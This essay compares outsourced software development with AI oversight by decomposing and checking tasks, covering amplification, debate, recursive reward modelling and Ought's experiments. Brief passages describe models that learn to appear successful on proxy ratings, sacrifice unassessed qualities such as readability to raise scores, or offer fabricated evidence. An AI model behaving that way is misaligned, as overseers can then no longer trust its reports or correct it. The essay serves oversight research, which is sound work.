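# What outsourced software work teaches about decomposing and checking tasks for AI oversight

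## Outsourced software projects and AI oversight by decomposition

Outsourcing means paying a separate company or freelancer to do work that the buyer could have done itself. Companies have bought software this way for decades. The client describes a program, and a vendor, often in another country, writes it. The client must then decide whether to accept code that none of its own staff wrote. Researchers in software engineering and management have learned a good deal from such projects about when a client can divide the work, specify it and check it on delivery, and when doing so costs more than it saves.

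People who work on AI safety face a similar decision. An AI system can produce work that the person responsible for it could not have produced, and several proposals for supervising such systems depend on dividing a large task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. People have long tried this in software projects, with money at stake. How much of their experience applies to AI depends on the kind of task and on who is available to check it.

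### From call for tender to maintenance

Suppose a bank wants a program that bills its business customers each month for payments and account services. The bank writes a requirement specification, which lists what the program must do, and sends it to software companies with a call for tender (an invitation to bid). At this stage the bank knows little about how any bidder would build the program, and the bidders know little about the bank's fees, customers and older systems.

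Bids can differ widely even when every bidder reads the same document. In *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009) studied a real tender by Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, which wanted a web-based system to keep track of its empirical studies. Simula sent the call for tender to 81 Norwegian consultancies, and 35 bid. Their prices, schedules and proposed ways of working varied so much that the researchers chose four companies with contrasting bids and had each build the system independently.

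After signing the contract, the client and vendor have to combine their knowledge. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, studied six projects that a large German financial institution outsourced to Indian vendors. In such projects, the client knows the business, which keeps changing, and the vendor has most of the technical knowledge. One approach is for key vendor staff to spend a transition period at the client's offices, where they learn its processes and existing systems and often work out the detailed specification with the client's staff. Alternatively, the client writes the specification, and perhaps even the design, in enough detail that the vendor can code from it without understanding the business.

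For the billing program, the client could teach the vendor why a customer with two merged accounts keeps the older tariff, or write a detailed specification with a rule that gives the right fee but not the reason for it. The vendor needs to understand less to follow the rule, but a programmer who has only the rule would have trouble noticing that it misses a case.

Most of the vendor's staff then write the code remotely. They soon know the program better than the client does, and the client follows their work through progress reports, questions and early versions. During this phase, clients often have to amend the specification and pass on more knowledge. They also spend effort on coordination (fitting their own staff's work to the vendor's) and control (making sure the vendor's work serves the client's aims). Dibbern and colleagues count all of this as extra costs, meaning everything the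 client spends beyond its payments to the vendor. In the German projects, these costs were substantially higher when the work required client-specific knowledge, which is knowledge of one client's business and systems that a vendor cannot get elsewhere.

On delivery, the bank runs an acceptance test, the test a client carries out before agreeing to pay. It might feed in last March's transactions and compare the new invoices with the ones it sent. A match shows only that the software reproduces March's invoices. It doesn't show what happens when a customer changes currency in the middle of a month, or whether another programmer could safely alter the code in two years' time. Safe alteration matters because maintenance, the repair and alteration of a program in use, can go on for years, while the people who knew why the code was written as it was move to other projects.

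Simula's case was outsourcing without offshoring, since the client and all four vendors were in Norway. Offshoring means moving work to another country, but writers disagree on whether it implies an outside vendor. Larsen, who studied cost estimation errors among Danish and Swedish firms, uses the word for moving any of a firm's activities abroad. Rai et al. (2009) use it for outsourcing a project to a vendor in another country. Larsen's broader sense is more useful because it separates where the work is done from who does it. A German bank that opens its own office in India to write code is offshoring without outsourcing, whereas one that buys code from an Indian company is doing both.

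Much of the best measurement comes from distributed development, which is software work shared among several sites, often all inside one company. These measurements can show how distance and dividing the work affect it, but not what happens when the two sides have different owners and a contract between them.

### Work that the overseer cannot judge whole

In AI oversight, the overseer takes the client's place. This is the person or weaker trusted model who must judge the work of a more capable AI system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, rank tasks by how much help this judge needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks directly, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A person cannot perform a robot's backflip but can recognise a good one. In still harder tasks, the overseer cannot tell good work from bad without help. For example, if AlphaZero, a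 program that plays Go far better than people do, proposes a move, only a player roughly as strong as AlphaZero can judge it.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. People need to judge a model's output during training as well as afterwards, because developers often train a model on people's ratings. If the raters cannot judge whether the output meets the real goal, they use something they can measure instead, such as user satisfaction, and a model trained hard on that measure may learn to appear successful without meeting the goal.

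People also miss errors in ordinary work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports a large simulation of delegated document work in 52 professional domains. Even the leading models of the time corrupted, on average, a quarter of a document's content over a long series of edits. The errors were sparse but severe, and they compounded silently. Sparse errors are hard to catch by reading samples, since most samples will contain none.

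Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave human checkers long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4, told them that the model was right most of the time but not always, and let them research the answers online. The checkers became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it is unclear whether people would catch a larger share of them.

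The proposed remedies, like the bank's project, involve dividing a task, delegating the parts, checking them and combining the results. The billing program might have separate parts to collect the month's transactions, calculate fees and print invoices. Different programmers can write these parts if they first agree on the interfaces, which describe how one part may use another. The bank then tests each part, joins them and runs the whole program.

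If a model writes the entire program and the overseer cannot follow it, she can still divide the work of checking it among helpers. One helper checks that the program collects every type of transaction in the specification, another works out the fee for a sample customer by hand, and the overseer combines their reports.

Both versions can fail where the two parts depend on each other. Suppose the collecting part records a cancelled payment as a second, negative transaction, and the calculating part charges a fee for every transaction. The customer then pays two fees for a payment that never went through, even though each part passes its own test. The two parts have a dependency, which means that a change in one may require a change in the other. A person who checks each part separately will miss it unless the interface covers cancellations.

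Three proposals apply this pattern to AI. Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification, in which an overseer answers a hard question by giving sub-questions to copies of a model and combining their answers. The model then learns to reproduce the combined answer, so its copies are more capable in the next round.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and each is rewarded only for winning. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the judge only has to decide the small point still in dispute at the end.

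*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduced recursive reward modelling, in which developers train a model on a user's feedback and then use it to help the user evaluate the next, more capable model. If the next model writes fantasy novels, the helper model might summarise the plot and check the grammar, so that rating each novel takes the user far less work than reading the whole book unaided.

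### Decomposable, specifiable, verifiable

A task is decomposable if people can divide it into parts and do each with little knowledge of the others. It is specifiable if the client can describe it in advance fully enough for a stranger to build the right thing. It is verifiable if checking whether the result is right takes much less effort than doing the work. These properties are easy to confuse because routine work often has all three, but other tasks often have only some of them.

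In a 2019 talk on delegating open-ended work, Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research non-profit Ought, mentioned the task of finding a helpful book for someone. Finding one for each of a hundred employees is perfectly decomposable, since a hundred people can take one name each. But nobody can write down beforehand what will help a particular reader, and checking a choice takes longer than making it, because the reader has to read the book.

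Leike and colleagues use the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. The task can be specified in one sentence, but it is hard to divide because a choice of road in one corner restricts the choices everywhere else. A route, once found, is easy to check by following it and ticking off the points. But if the answer is that no such route exists, there is no route to follow, and in general nobody knows a way to check the answer that takes much less work than searching again.

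Leike and colleagues concede that yes-or-no questions can violate their assumption that evaluating is easier than producing, and they suggest asking for an explanation along with the answer. For the round trip, adding an explanation makes the assumption hold only when the answer is "yes".

A logo is the reverse case, because it is hard to describe or divide but can be easy to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents and people, gives "design a compelling logo" as an example of a highly subjective task. A shop owner cannot describe the logo she wants, and she cannot split the lettering and the colours between designers who never see each other's work. But she knows at once whether she likes a draft. The task is verifiable if the standard is whether she likes the logo, but not if it is whether customers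 remember it in five years.

In what Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition, the delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome, and otherwise keeps splitting it until every part has one. Splitting sometimes achieves this. In an example from Stuhlmüller's talk, a person who asks whether to have laser eye surgery may get two plausible answers and be unable to tell which is better, but can easily check a summary of the factors that ten Reddit posts discuss.

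The rule assumes that splitting a task will produce something useful, and Ought (2018) described a case where it may not. A group must solve a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, but no member may spend more than fifteen minutes on it. An ordinary reader would have learned the necessary concepts by solving the earlier exercises, but nobody in the group has done them. The work is hard to divide even though the problem may be fully specified and its answer easy to check.

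### Earlier comparisons, and two differences

Stuhlmüller treated delegating to human experts and to machines as overlapping versions of one problem, in which a person consults experts who care only about the payment or score they will receive. She cannot simply check the results, which may be ten years away, and she cannot check the full reasoning because the experts know more than she does. Leike and colleagues compared their scheme to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to them.

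Tomašev and colleagues borrow two ideas from the economics of organisations: the principal-agent problem, in which the delegate has aims of its own, and transaction cost economics, which compares the cost of doing a job inside the firm with the cost of negotiating and monitoring a contract. Dibbern and colleagues had applied transaction cost economics to the Indian projects and found that it explained too little. Most of the client's extra costs arose because client and vendor knew different things, without any threat that the vendor would take advantage. If the same holds for AI, delegating to even an entirely honest model would be costly wherever the overseer's knowledge is hard to hand over.

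Programmers have compared outsourcing to working with language models from experience. *The GPU Is the New Bangalore*, an essay on a software developer's blog, argues that code from a language model poses no inherently new problems, and that the habits that once separated good offshore projects from expensive failures apply equally to it: writing detailed specifications, breaking the work into reviewable pieces, and reading what comes back.

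The software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis (July 2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, accepts most of the management advice, including that a client who outsources must keep enough expertise to specify the work, integrate it, assess its quality and replace the supplier. He cites Boeing as a warning. The company spread major sections of its 787 across a global network of suppliers, weakened its ability to see and fix problems at their source, and finished nearly three years late. But Spinellis thinks an AI agent differs from an ordinary supplier, and he seems the better guide on this point because the differences he lists directly affect checking.

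Most of the differences between outsourcing software work and delegating it to an AI agent arise because the vendor was human. An agent can make thousands of changes before a person completes one, so a small misunderstanding can turn into thousands of consistent errors. Managers have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in people, but have had little practice detecting fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise. An agent will also often carry out an instruction that is formally correct but absurd in context, where a conscientious employee may object.

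Some differences between outsourced teams and AI models favour AI. In the German bank's projects, cultural distance and staff turnover raised the client's costs. Using a model avoids staff turnover and time-zone differences, although Spinellis notes that the provider may change the model's behaviour without notice. Findings about how tasks divide are therefore likely to transfer to AI better than findings about how people get along at a distance.

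The other main difference is that a software client who can't judge the work can usually hire someone who can, while AI oversight may involve work that no available expert can judge. Simula paid a research institute that specialised in human-computer interaction to assess how usable its four systems were, and brought in experts on commercial software to assess how easy they would be to maintain.

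Recchia and colleagues found signs of this problem when they reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. Part of the gain probably came from participants who knew things the model did not. On factual questions, those who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly, which fits a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. People's advantage in knowledge shrinks as models improve. An overseer who has lost that advantage, and can find no expert who still has it, must judge the whole by combining judgements of its parts. A task that divides badly is therefore a much more serious obstacle for her than for a bank that can pay someone to read the code.

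## Dividing a software project among distant teams

How well a program divides depends partly on the program and partly on where people split it. Programmers worked out much of the theory around 1970, and companies tested it later, when they began to spread large projects over several countries.

### Hiding decisions behind interfaces

By the early 1970s, programmers already split large programs into modules, expecting that separate groups could then write them with little communication. The usual advice didn't cover how to choose where to divide a program. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, addressed that question using a program that one good programmer could write in a week or two.

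The program makes an index from lines of text, such as book titles. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, so that "Bleak House" also yields "House Bleak". It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a title under any of its words.

Parnas expected most programmers to divide this program by the order of its steps. One module reads and stores the lines, another makes the shifted versions, another sorts them and another prints them, while a small master module runs the others in turn. Each module is short and has a clear job. But the modules work directly on the same tables in memory, so everyone who writes one has to know how those tables are laid out.

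In Parnas's alternative, a separate module stores the lines, and no other module touches the stored text. A programmer who needs the third letter of the second word in line ten calls a function that returns it. Only the programmer who writes the storage module needs to know where that letter is in memory. Parnas called this information hiding, where each module hides one design decision from the people who write the others. He then discussed five decisions that someone might later want to change.

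| Decision that changes | Modules to alter if the cuts follow the steps | Modules to alter if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All | One |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | One |
| Storing the shifted lines as an index and not in full | Three | One |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | At least two | One |

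Both versions could be the same program once assembled, down to the algorithms, but they divide the work differently. Parnas defined a module as an assignment of responsibility rather than a piece of code, which makes his argument directly useful for distant teams. If each module is a step in the program, the teams have to design the shared tables together before they can work separately, whereas if each module hides a design decision, they mainly have to agree on the names of some functions and their inputs and outputs.

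Parnas had not measured any of this on a large project. He reasoned through the changes, said his judgment of which version was easier to understand was subjective, and reported that students had used the hiding design successfully in class. He also found that his description of the shifting module revealed too much, even though he was a careful designer and the project was only a week's work. It fixed the order in which the shifted lines came out, which the other modules did not need, and so ruled out some reasonable designs. The method also starts from a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, so it is only as good as the designer's predictions.

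Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that an organisation's structure often determines how a system is divided before any designer decides. Two parts of a system can interact only if the groups that designed them have agreed on any interface the parts need. A diagram of the parts and their connections will therefore match a diagram of the groups and their channels of communication, except where one group designed several parts. In one of Conway's examples, an organisation assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run) for the language COBOL, and three people to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

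The *Harvard Business Review* rejected the article, Conway later recalled, on the grounds that he had not proved his thesis. The objection was fair, since Conway acknowledged in a note that the matching might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. The more interesting claim, that the organisation shapes the design, rests on anecdotes like the one about the compilers. But one practical consequence of Conway's law, as Fred Brooks named it in *The Mythical Man-Month*, doesn't depend on the whole thesis. If a design needs two groups to talk a great deal, a manager who has put those groups in different countries has made the design hard to pursue, perhaps before anyone has thought of it.

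### Counting what crosses between sites

Suppose the bank's billing program has six modules. A collects the transactions, B keeps customer records, and C combines the two into a monthly statement for each customer. D calculates fees from that statement, E applies discounts, and F prints the invoices. Seven pairs of modules depend on each other: AB, AC, BC, CD, DE, DF and EF. The bank wants to give three modules to each of two sites.

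If one site takes A, B and C and the other takes D, E and F, only the CD dependency crosses between them. The sites have to agree on what a monthly statement contains, and can then work mostly apart. If one site instead takes A, B and D and the other takes C, E and F, each still has three modules, but five dependencies cross (AC, BC, CD, DE and DF), and the sites have to agree on an interface for each.

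Now suppose the programmers discover two more dependencies after work has begun. Customers with many transactions get a discount, and A records a cancelled payment as a second, negative transaction, so E must recognise cancellations (AE). When two accounts merge, the invoice must show both old account numbers, so F depends on how B stores them (BF). The better split now has three crossing dependencies instead of one, and the worse split has seven. The bank cannot get below three by dividing these modules differently between two sites.

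A count like this gives every dependency equal weight, though some take more work than others. An interface that nobody touches for two years takes very little work, while a table whose layout changes every week can keep both sites busy. A manager can use the count to limit the number of dependencies between sites, and Parnas's method to reduce the work the remaining ones require.

### Integration at Lucent

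Herbsleb and Grinter (1999), in *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, studied a project whose managers had followed some of this advice. The telecommunications company Lucent was developing a complex telephony product at a site in Britain and another in Germany, so the work was distributed within one company rather than outsourced. Lucent had divided the architecture so that no component was split between the sites. In ten initial interviews, managers and technical leads named integration, or joining the separate parts into a working product, as an area of difficulty, and the researchers held eight more interviews about it.

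The project had a 40-step integration plan that depended on components being ready on schedule. When they weren't, the developers changed the plan weekly. Some developers later concluded that the plan had also left out a necessary first step, which was to assemble the hardware and software that the product ran on. These came from other Lucent divisions and other companies, and nobody could test the product on them until they were assembled. None of the developers knew the underlying technologies well enough, and many of the people who did were in the United States.

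The interface specifications consisted mainly of diagrams showing which messages passed between processes. They lacked details such as message types and required response times, and developers filled the gaps with assumptions. To test their own components, the teams wrote simulators to stand in for each other's code. The simulators hid the conflicts between these assumptions until the teams first tried to integrate the real components. This is a problem for contract-first decomposition, the rule of splitting a task until every part has a precise test, because the people who wrote the tests at Lucent shared the misunderstandings of the people who wrote the parts.

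Developers did catch many likely conflicts in time and settle them informally, but they seldom wrote the agreements down. In one case, they agreed that one component would check all its data before sending it to another. Testers who didn't know this fed bad data to the receiving component and filed a series of bug reports. Herbsleb and Grinter doubted that fuller specifications would have made such agreements unnecessary, because developers often based the agreements on what they had learned while designing the components.

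Keeping the sites apart caused further trouble. Each site had its own system for tracking changes, which at first let developers get changes into their local version quickly. But during integration the same fault could appear in both systems under different numbers, and two people could each fix it, usually creating new bugs. The board that approved changes for the whole project knew the code from one site much better than the new code from the other, and for a long time its members did not realise how much trouble their decisions were causing at the other site. Adding an architect from that site to the board largely solved this.

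Conflicts like these are about how and when people work, so a good modular design would not have removed them. Companies also do not always divide work by module. *The Geography of Coordination*, by Grinter, Herbsleb and Perry, describes organisations that divided work among sites by product structure, area of expertise, process step or customisation, and reports difficulties with every arrangement.

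Developers discovered other conflicts only by accident. One learned in a chance conversation that he and a co-worker had contradictory ideas about which circuit board would carry a particular chip. They settled it in a few minutes. A rule requiring people to discuss every known dependency would not have helped, because neither had known there was anything to discuss.

This was a hard case, since both the product and the British site were new. The researchers had also asked specifically about what went wrong. Late components and changing requirements are common everywhere, so without a similar single-site project for comparison, it is difficult to say how much of the trouble came from distance. Later studies at Lucent compared delay in single-site and multi-site work, and *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination* (Herbsleb, 2016) attributes the added delay largely to the greater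 number of people that multi-site work involved.

### Reading dependencies from the record of changes

A manager can look for dependencies in a program's change records before splitting it up. Large projects record each piece of work, such as a repair or a new feature, together with the code it changed. If two parts of a program keep changing in the same piece of work, they probably depend on each other, even if the design documents show no connection. Mockus and Weiss, in *Globalization by Chunking* (2001), used such records to decide which code a company should move to another site. Their method finds tightly coupled work that spans several sites, then looks for candidates to move among chunks of software that seldom change along with anything outside them. If the billing program had been in use for a year and forty repairs had changed both A and E, the bank would have known about AE before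 dividing the program.

The same records can show which people need to talk. *Identification of coordination requirements* (Cataldo, Wagstrom and Herbsleb, 2006) introduced a technique for this. In the large project it analysed, developers often needed to coordinate with people on other teams, and the people they needed to coordinate with changed a great deal over time. Work took less time when the people who needed to coordinate did so. As the project went on, developers' use of electronic communication came to match these needs more closely, especially among the most productive developers.

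Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, later applied the technique to projects at two companies. It starts with a table TA of which developers changed which files and a table TD of how often each pair of files changed together. Multiplying them as TA × TD × TAᵀ (the last term is TA with its rows and columns swapped) gives a table of how far each developer's work depends on each other developer's. The measure they call congruence is then a simple fraction:

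congruence = pairs who need to coordinate and do ÷ pairs who need to coordinate

Suppose each module of the billing program has one developer, and developers coordinate only with people at their own site. With A, B and C at one site and D, E and F at the other, six of the seven pairs who need to coordinate can do so, and congruence is 0.86. Under the worse split, congruence is two out of seven, or 0.29. The discovery of AE and BF adds two pairs who need to coordinate, so congruence under the better split falls to six out of nine, or 0.67, even though the developers' locations and communication haven't changed.

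Each project was distributed within a single company. In one, 114 developers in eight teams at three North American locations wrote software for a data storage product. In the other, 380 developers in 37 teams across Europe and India wrote software for cars. Each company made a single team responsible for each component, in line with the theory. Even so, 2,340 of the 4,170 change requests in the car project involved more than one team. In the storage project, congruence based on team membership was at most 0.42 for every file, so for a typical change to any file, most pairs of developers who needed to coordinate were in different teams.

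Cataldo and Herbsleb estimated how much this mattered by comparing files with the lowest and highest congruence, holding file size and other factors constant. In the storage project, the file with the highest congruence was 18.6 percent less likely to need a repair after release. In the car project, the difference was 7.6 percent for faults found in late testing. Higher congruence was also associated with faster work. These associations are modest, and congruence may not have caused all of the improvement, since work that naturally falls to one team may be easier in ways the controls don't capture.

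Their earlier work had also found that files changing together were a better predictor of who needed to coordinate than explicit references between files. Someone who judges a split only by the interfaces in the code will therefore miss some dependencies. Change records miss some too. According to *The Role of Domain Knowledge and Cross-Functional Communication in Socio-Technical Coordination*, most research of this kind concentrates on developers and code and overlooks analysts, testers and managers. This gap is serious for outsourcing, where the most important dependency may be between a vendor's programmer and the one person at the bank who understands the old tariffs.

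### Modularity and unexpected costs

Surveys of offshoring cover many more companies than these studies do, but their measures are cruder and little of the work is software. Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2013), in *Uncovering the Hidden Costs of Offshoring*, analysed 531 cases in which American and European firms had moved a service abroad. Firms had outsourced 52 percent of these services and kept the rest in-house at their own sites. On average, savings fell 6.7 percentage points short of what the firm had expected. The shortfall was 7.9 points for outsourced services and 5.3 for those kept in-house. The study excluded the few cases that saved more than expected, so the true average gap is somewhat smaller. The gap was wider for outsourced services because firms had expected more from them, although they saved no less than in-house ones.

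Outsourced services had larger shortfalls when the task was complex and when it depended heavily on the client's own processes. Neither factor clearly affected services that firms kept in-house, where the shortfall grew with the overall scale and spread of the firm's offshoring. Larsen and colleagues suggest that firms can better manage and plan for complex tasks internally. If so, the in-company studies of software may understate the problems caused by a dependency between sites when the other site belongs to a vendor. This evidence is indirect, because the ratings of complexity and dependence were vendors' averages for each type of service, not ratings of the particular projects.

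Larsen surveyed Danish and Swedish firms to find out what happens when a firm misjudges the cost of moving an activity. The survey covered 224 activities, 62 percent of them production and most of them still in-house. Managers rated how actual costs compared with expected ones and how well the activity performed after the move. They also rated how modular it was, such as whether manuals and procedures defined its interfaces, and how much it relied on continuing communication with the home unit. Activities that cost more than expected tended to perform worse. Modularity weakened this link, and continuing communication appeared to strengthen it, though the evidence on communication was weaker. Larsen's explanation is that unexpected costs are a local problem, which a self-contained unit can deal with itself but a unit in constant contact with home has to negotiate over.

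This seems to contradict Herbsleb and Grinter, who wanted more contact between sites, but Larsen's detailed results resolve most of the conflict. When firms had estimated their costs well, activities with a lot of communication did better than those with little, and highly modular ones did slightly worse than the rest. When firms had badly underestimated their costs, activities with a lot of communication did only about as well as those with little. Modularity seems to hurt slightly when things go to plan and help when they don't. The survey also cannot separate the effect of communication from the effect of the work that requires it, and firms probably communicate most about work they could not divide cleanly.

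### How much a manager can know in advance

A manager can check some conditions for a good split before work starts. She can count the known dependencies between sites and see whether each interface exposes more than it needs to. She can also make sure that both sites track changes the same way and that the people who approve changes know the code at both. Herbsleb and Grinter also advise spending the travel budget early, because developers who have met find every later form of contact easier.

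It is harder to tell whether the dependencies will stay as they are. Herbsleb and Grinter recommend splitting only well-understood products, or parts of products, whose plans, processes and interfaces are likely to be stable. A manager can check this reasonably well for a program with years of change records, but mostly has to guess for a new one. Conway thought the first design is almost never the best, so communication needs change as the design improves, and he wanted organisations flexible enough to change with them. The changing needs that Cataldo and colleagues measured fit this view. Distant sites are not very flexible, however, because a team that has spent a year on D, E and F knows things about them that nobody at the other site knows.

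This is a reason to write the first version of a program in one place and divide the work once the interfaces have settled, although a company that needs the staff of both sites from the start may not be able to wait. Even a long record covers only the kinds of change that people have already made. If no two of the bank's customers have ever merged their accounts, nothing in the record will connect B with F. An overseer who divides a question that nobody has answered before has even less information, because there is no record of which parts turned out to depend on each other.

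## Dividing a question among people or models who each see only a part

An overseer who faces a new question has to guess how to divide it, try that division, and learn from the answers whether it worked. Amplification uses this process to train models. It assumes that people or models can solve hard problems in pieces. Researchers can partly test that assumption without any AI by giving the pieces to people who don't know the whole problem.

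### Amplification, step by step

Christiano and colleagues call the overseer H and the model X. Together they answer a question Q as follows:

1. H reads Q and writes a sub-question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers it.
3. H reads the answer and writes another sub-question, and so on until she has asked k of them.
4. H uses the sub-answers to write her answer to Q.
5. Training adjusts X to give H's answer when it receives Q alone.
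6. H and the new X start again with another question.

In symbols, where Q₁ to Qₖ are the sub-questions:

new X(Q) ≈ H(Q, X(Q₁), …, X(Qₖ))

X begins by answering at random, so at first H works alone and X learns to copy the answers she can give without help. X's answers then help her with slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy her answers to those too. Suppose she asks five sub-questions each time and training works perfectly. After one round X can do what H does alone. After two rounds it can do what H does with five assistants like herself, and after five rounds it matches a team of 781 (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625). Each round needs only H and five copies of X, so nobody has to assemble the full team.

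One of the paper's examples is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask which design serves passengers better, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. She then has to weigh shorter waits against higher costs. There is no outside measure for this trade-off, so X has to learn her values from the way she combines the answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to another, and the question is where a number ends up after many applications of the rule. To find where a number is after 40 steps, H asks where it is after 20, and then where that result goes in 20 more. On all five problems, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of H, and the researchers acknowledge that the tests don't show whether people can divide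 interesting real tasks.

Amplification produces good answers only if a human, H, and several copies of a model, X, do better together than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues consider this a modest requirement. The copies can work one after another, and the division can be very inefficient. If ten copies do only ten percent better than one, X still has something better to imitate, whereas a bank would soon stop paying ten programmers for a ten percent gain. This answers much of the worry about coordination overhead, but it doesn't help with hidden dependencies. A sub-question that leaves out a necessary fact tends to produce a wrong answer, however much time the copies have.

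Errors must also not build up from round to round. If H needs five sub-answers and each is right 95 percent of the time, all five are right only 77 percent of the time. If five answers that are each right 77 percent of the time then become the sub-answers to a harder question, all five are right only 28 percent of the time. These figures are pessimistic, since H would notice some errors and could often manage without one of the answers. In the toy problems, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next.

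For the answers to be honest as well, each copy must try only to answer the question it receives, and H must be able to judge every step she relies on. Christiano and colleagues expect the copies to have no competing interests because their training covers only the task. That is the aim of the training, but a trained model may turn out differently. In a 2018 talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller argued that a bad outcome would at least have to come through a series of steps that people had endorsed, though he called this far from a guarantee. After training, X answers Q directly, perhaps by a method quite unlike the division it learned from, so H has no sub-answers to inspect.

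### Dividing the evaluation

In recursive reward modelling, the overseer divides up the evaluation of a result but doesn't prescribe how the model produces it. Leike and colleagues describe it as a form of amplification in which the model learns from ratings. If the task is to write the bank's billing program, one helper model might check the fees and another the invoices, and the overseer turns their reports into a rating. The model being trained can then find ways of writing the program that the overseer would never have thought of, which is harder if it learns by imitating her answers.

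The drawback is that the evaluator has to think of everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that a model may push any aspect she forgets to assess in an arbitrary direction. If none of the helpers checks whether another programmer could alter the code, training doesn't reward the model for keeping the code readable, and it rewards sacrificing readability whenever that improves the rating. In amplification, a forgotten sub-question leaves H less well informed, but training doesn't reward the model for exploiting the omission.

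Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. This would help if the second model knows what the user cares about, which is part of what the overseer is trying to teach. They leave open whether small mistakes by an early helper lead to larger ones in later models.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought wanted to know how far human thinking can be broken into parts, which is the question behind factored cognition. In the scheme Stuhlmüller described, each sub-question goes to a different person, who sees only that question, some notes, and the answers to any further sub-questions they ask. Each person's time limit, which might be 15 minutes, is meant to keep them from building up an understanding that isn't in the written record. A model can then learn to imitate each step from the record alone.

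From September to November 2018, Ought ran a looser version called Relay. Programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. One simple puzzle is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code so far to someone new to the work. Players didn't have to divide the problem in any particular way. In all, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, solving four of them in about 47 hours of total work.

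The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The average problem in the relay received seven turns, or 70 minutes, so a single competent programmer given the same time would probably have solved far more than four problems. But the organisers didn't run that comparison, and some players couldn't have solved the puzzles under any conditions.

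The notes could take too long to read. One player later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading the problem and what others had tried. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on a problem, but a mistake in one line of code remained at the end, probably because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it.

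Turns went better when an earlier player had left a piece of work that made sense by itself. In one problem about prime numbers, the next step was to write a fast test for primes, which a newcomer could do without understanding the rest. Ought listed habits that seemed to help, such as spending part of a turn preparing for the next player, writing tests for sub-problems, and marking which tasks were ready to start. These are also good habits in outsourced projects.

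Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies work best. Most players were strangers with little practice, their skill varied widely, and the failures could have come from the choice of problems or the software. The relay is better evidence of how hard it is to hand over unfinished work than of whether the thinking can be divided.

In the same period, Ought tested a stricter division on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Groups of seven to ten people met for hour-long sessions, and each person usually had 90 seconds per sub-question. Questions that take one reader five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. Ought believed the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. Slowness is acceptable by Christiano and colleagues' standard, but the division would still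 have to produce better answers than one reader can, and these tests didn't show that it did.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought later divided the checking instead of the work, which is closer to what a client does on delivery. Ought (2020) used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and built an argument for the claim from sub-claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that might undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

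The main analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Ought also tried giving judges only the claim, or the claim with quotations but no sub-claims.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

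The divided check let through only one false claim in 25, which is encouraging, but Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, separately for each row, to keep false acceptances rare. With other reasonable pass marks, accuracy on the longer arguments fell to 59 or 55 percent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the results don't establish that the longer arguments did better than quotations alone.

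Many of the mistakes happened because the judges lacked context. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. Elsewhere the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation was enough to correct the impression. The step looked sound by itself, just as each part of the billing program passed its own test.

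Judges also missed gaps in arguments they could see in full. One argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which cannot show that something is missing. Ought concluded that many steps were still too complex, so dividing an argument into steps had not made each one easy to judge.

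### Books, and then programs

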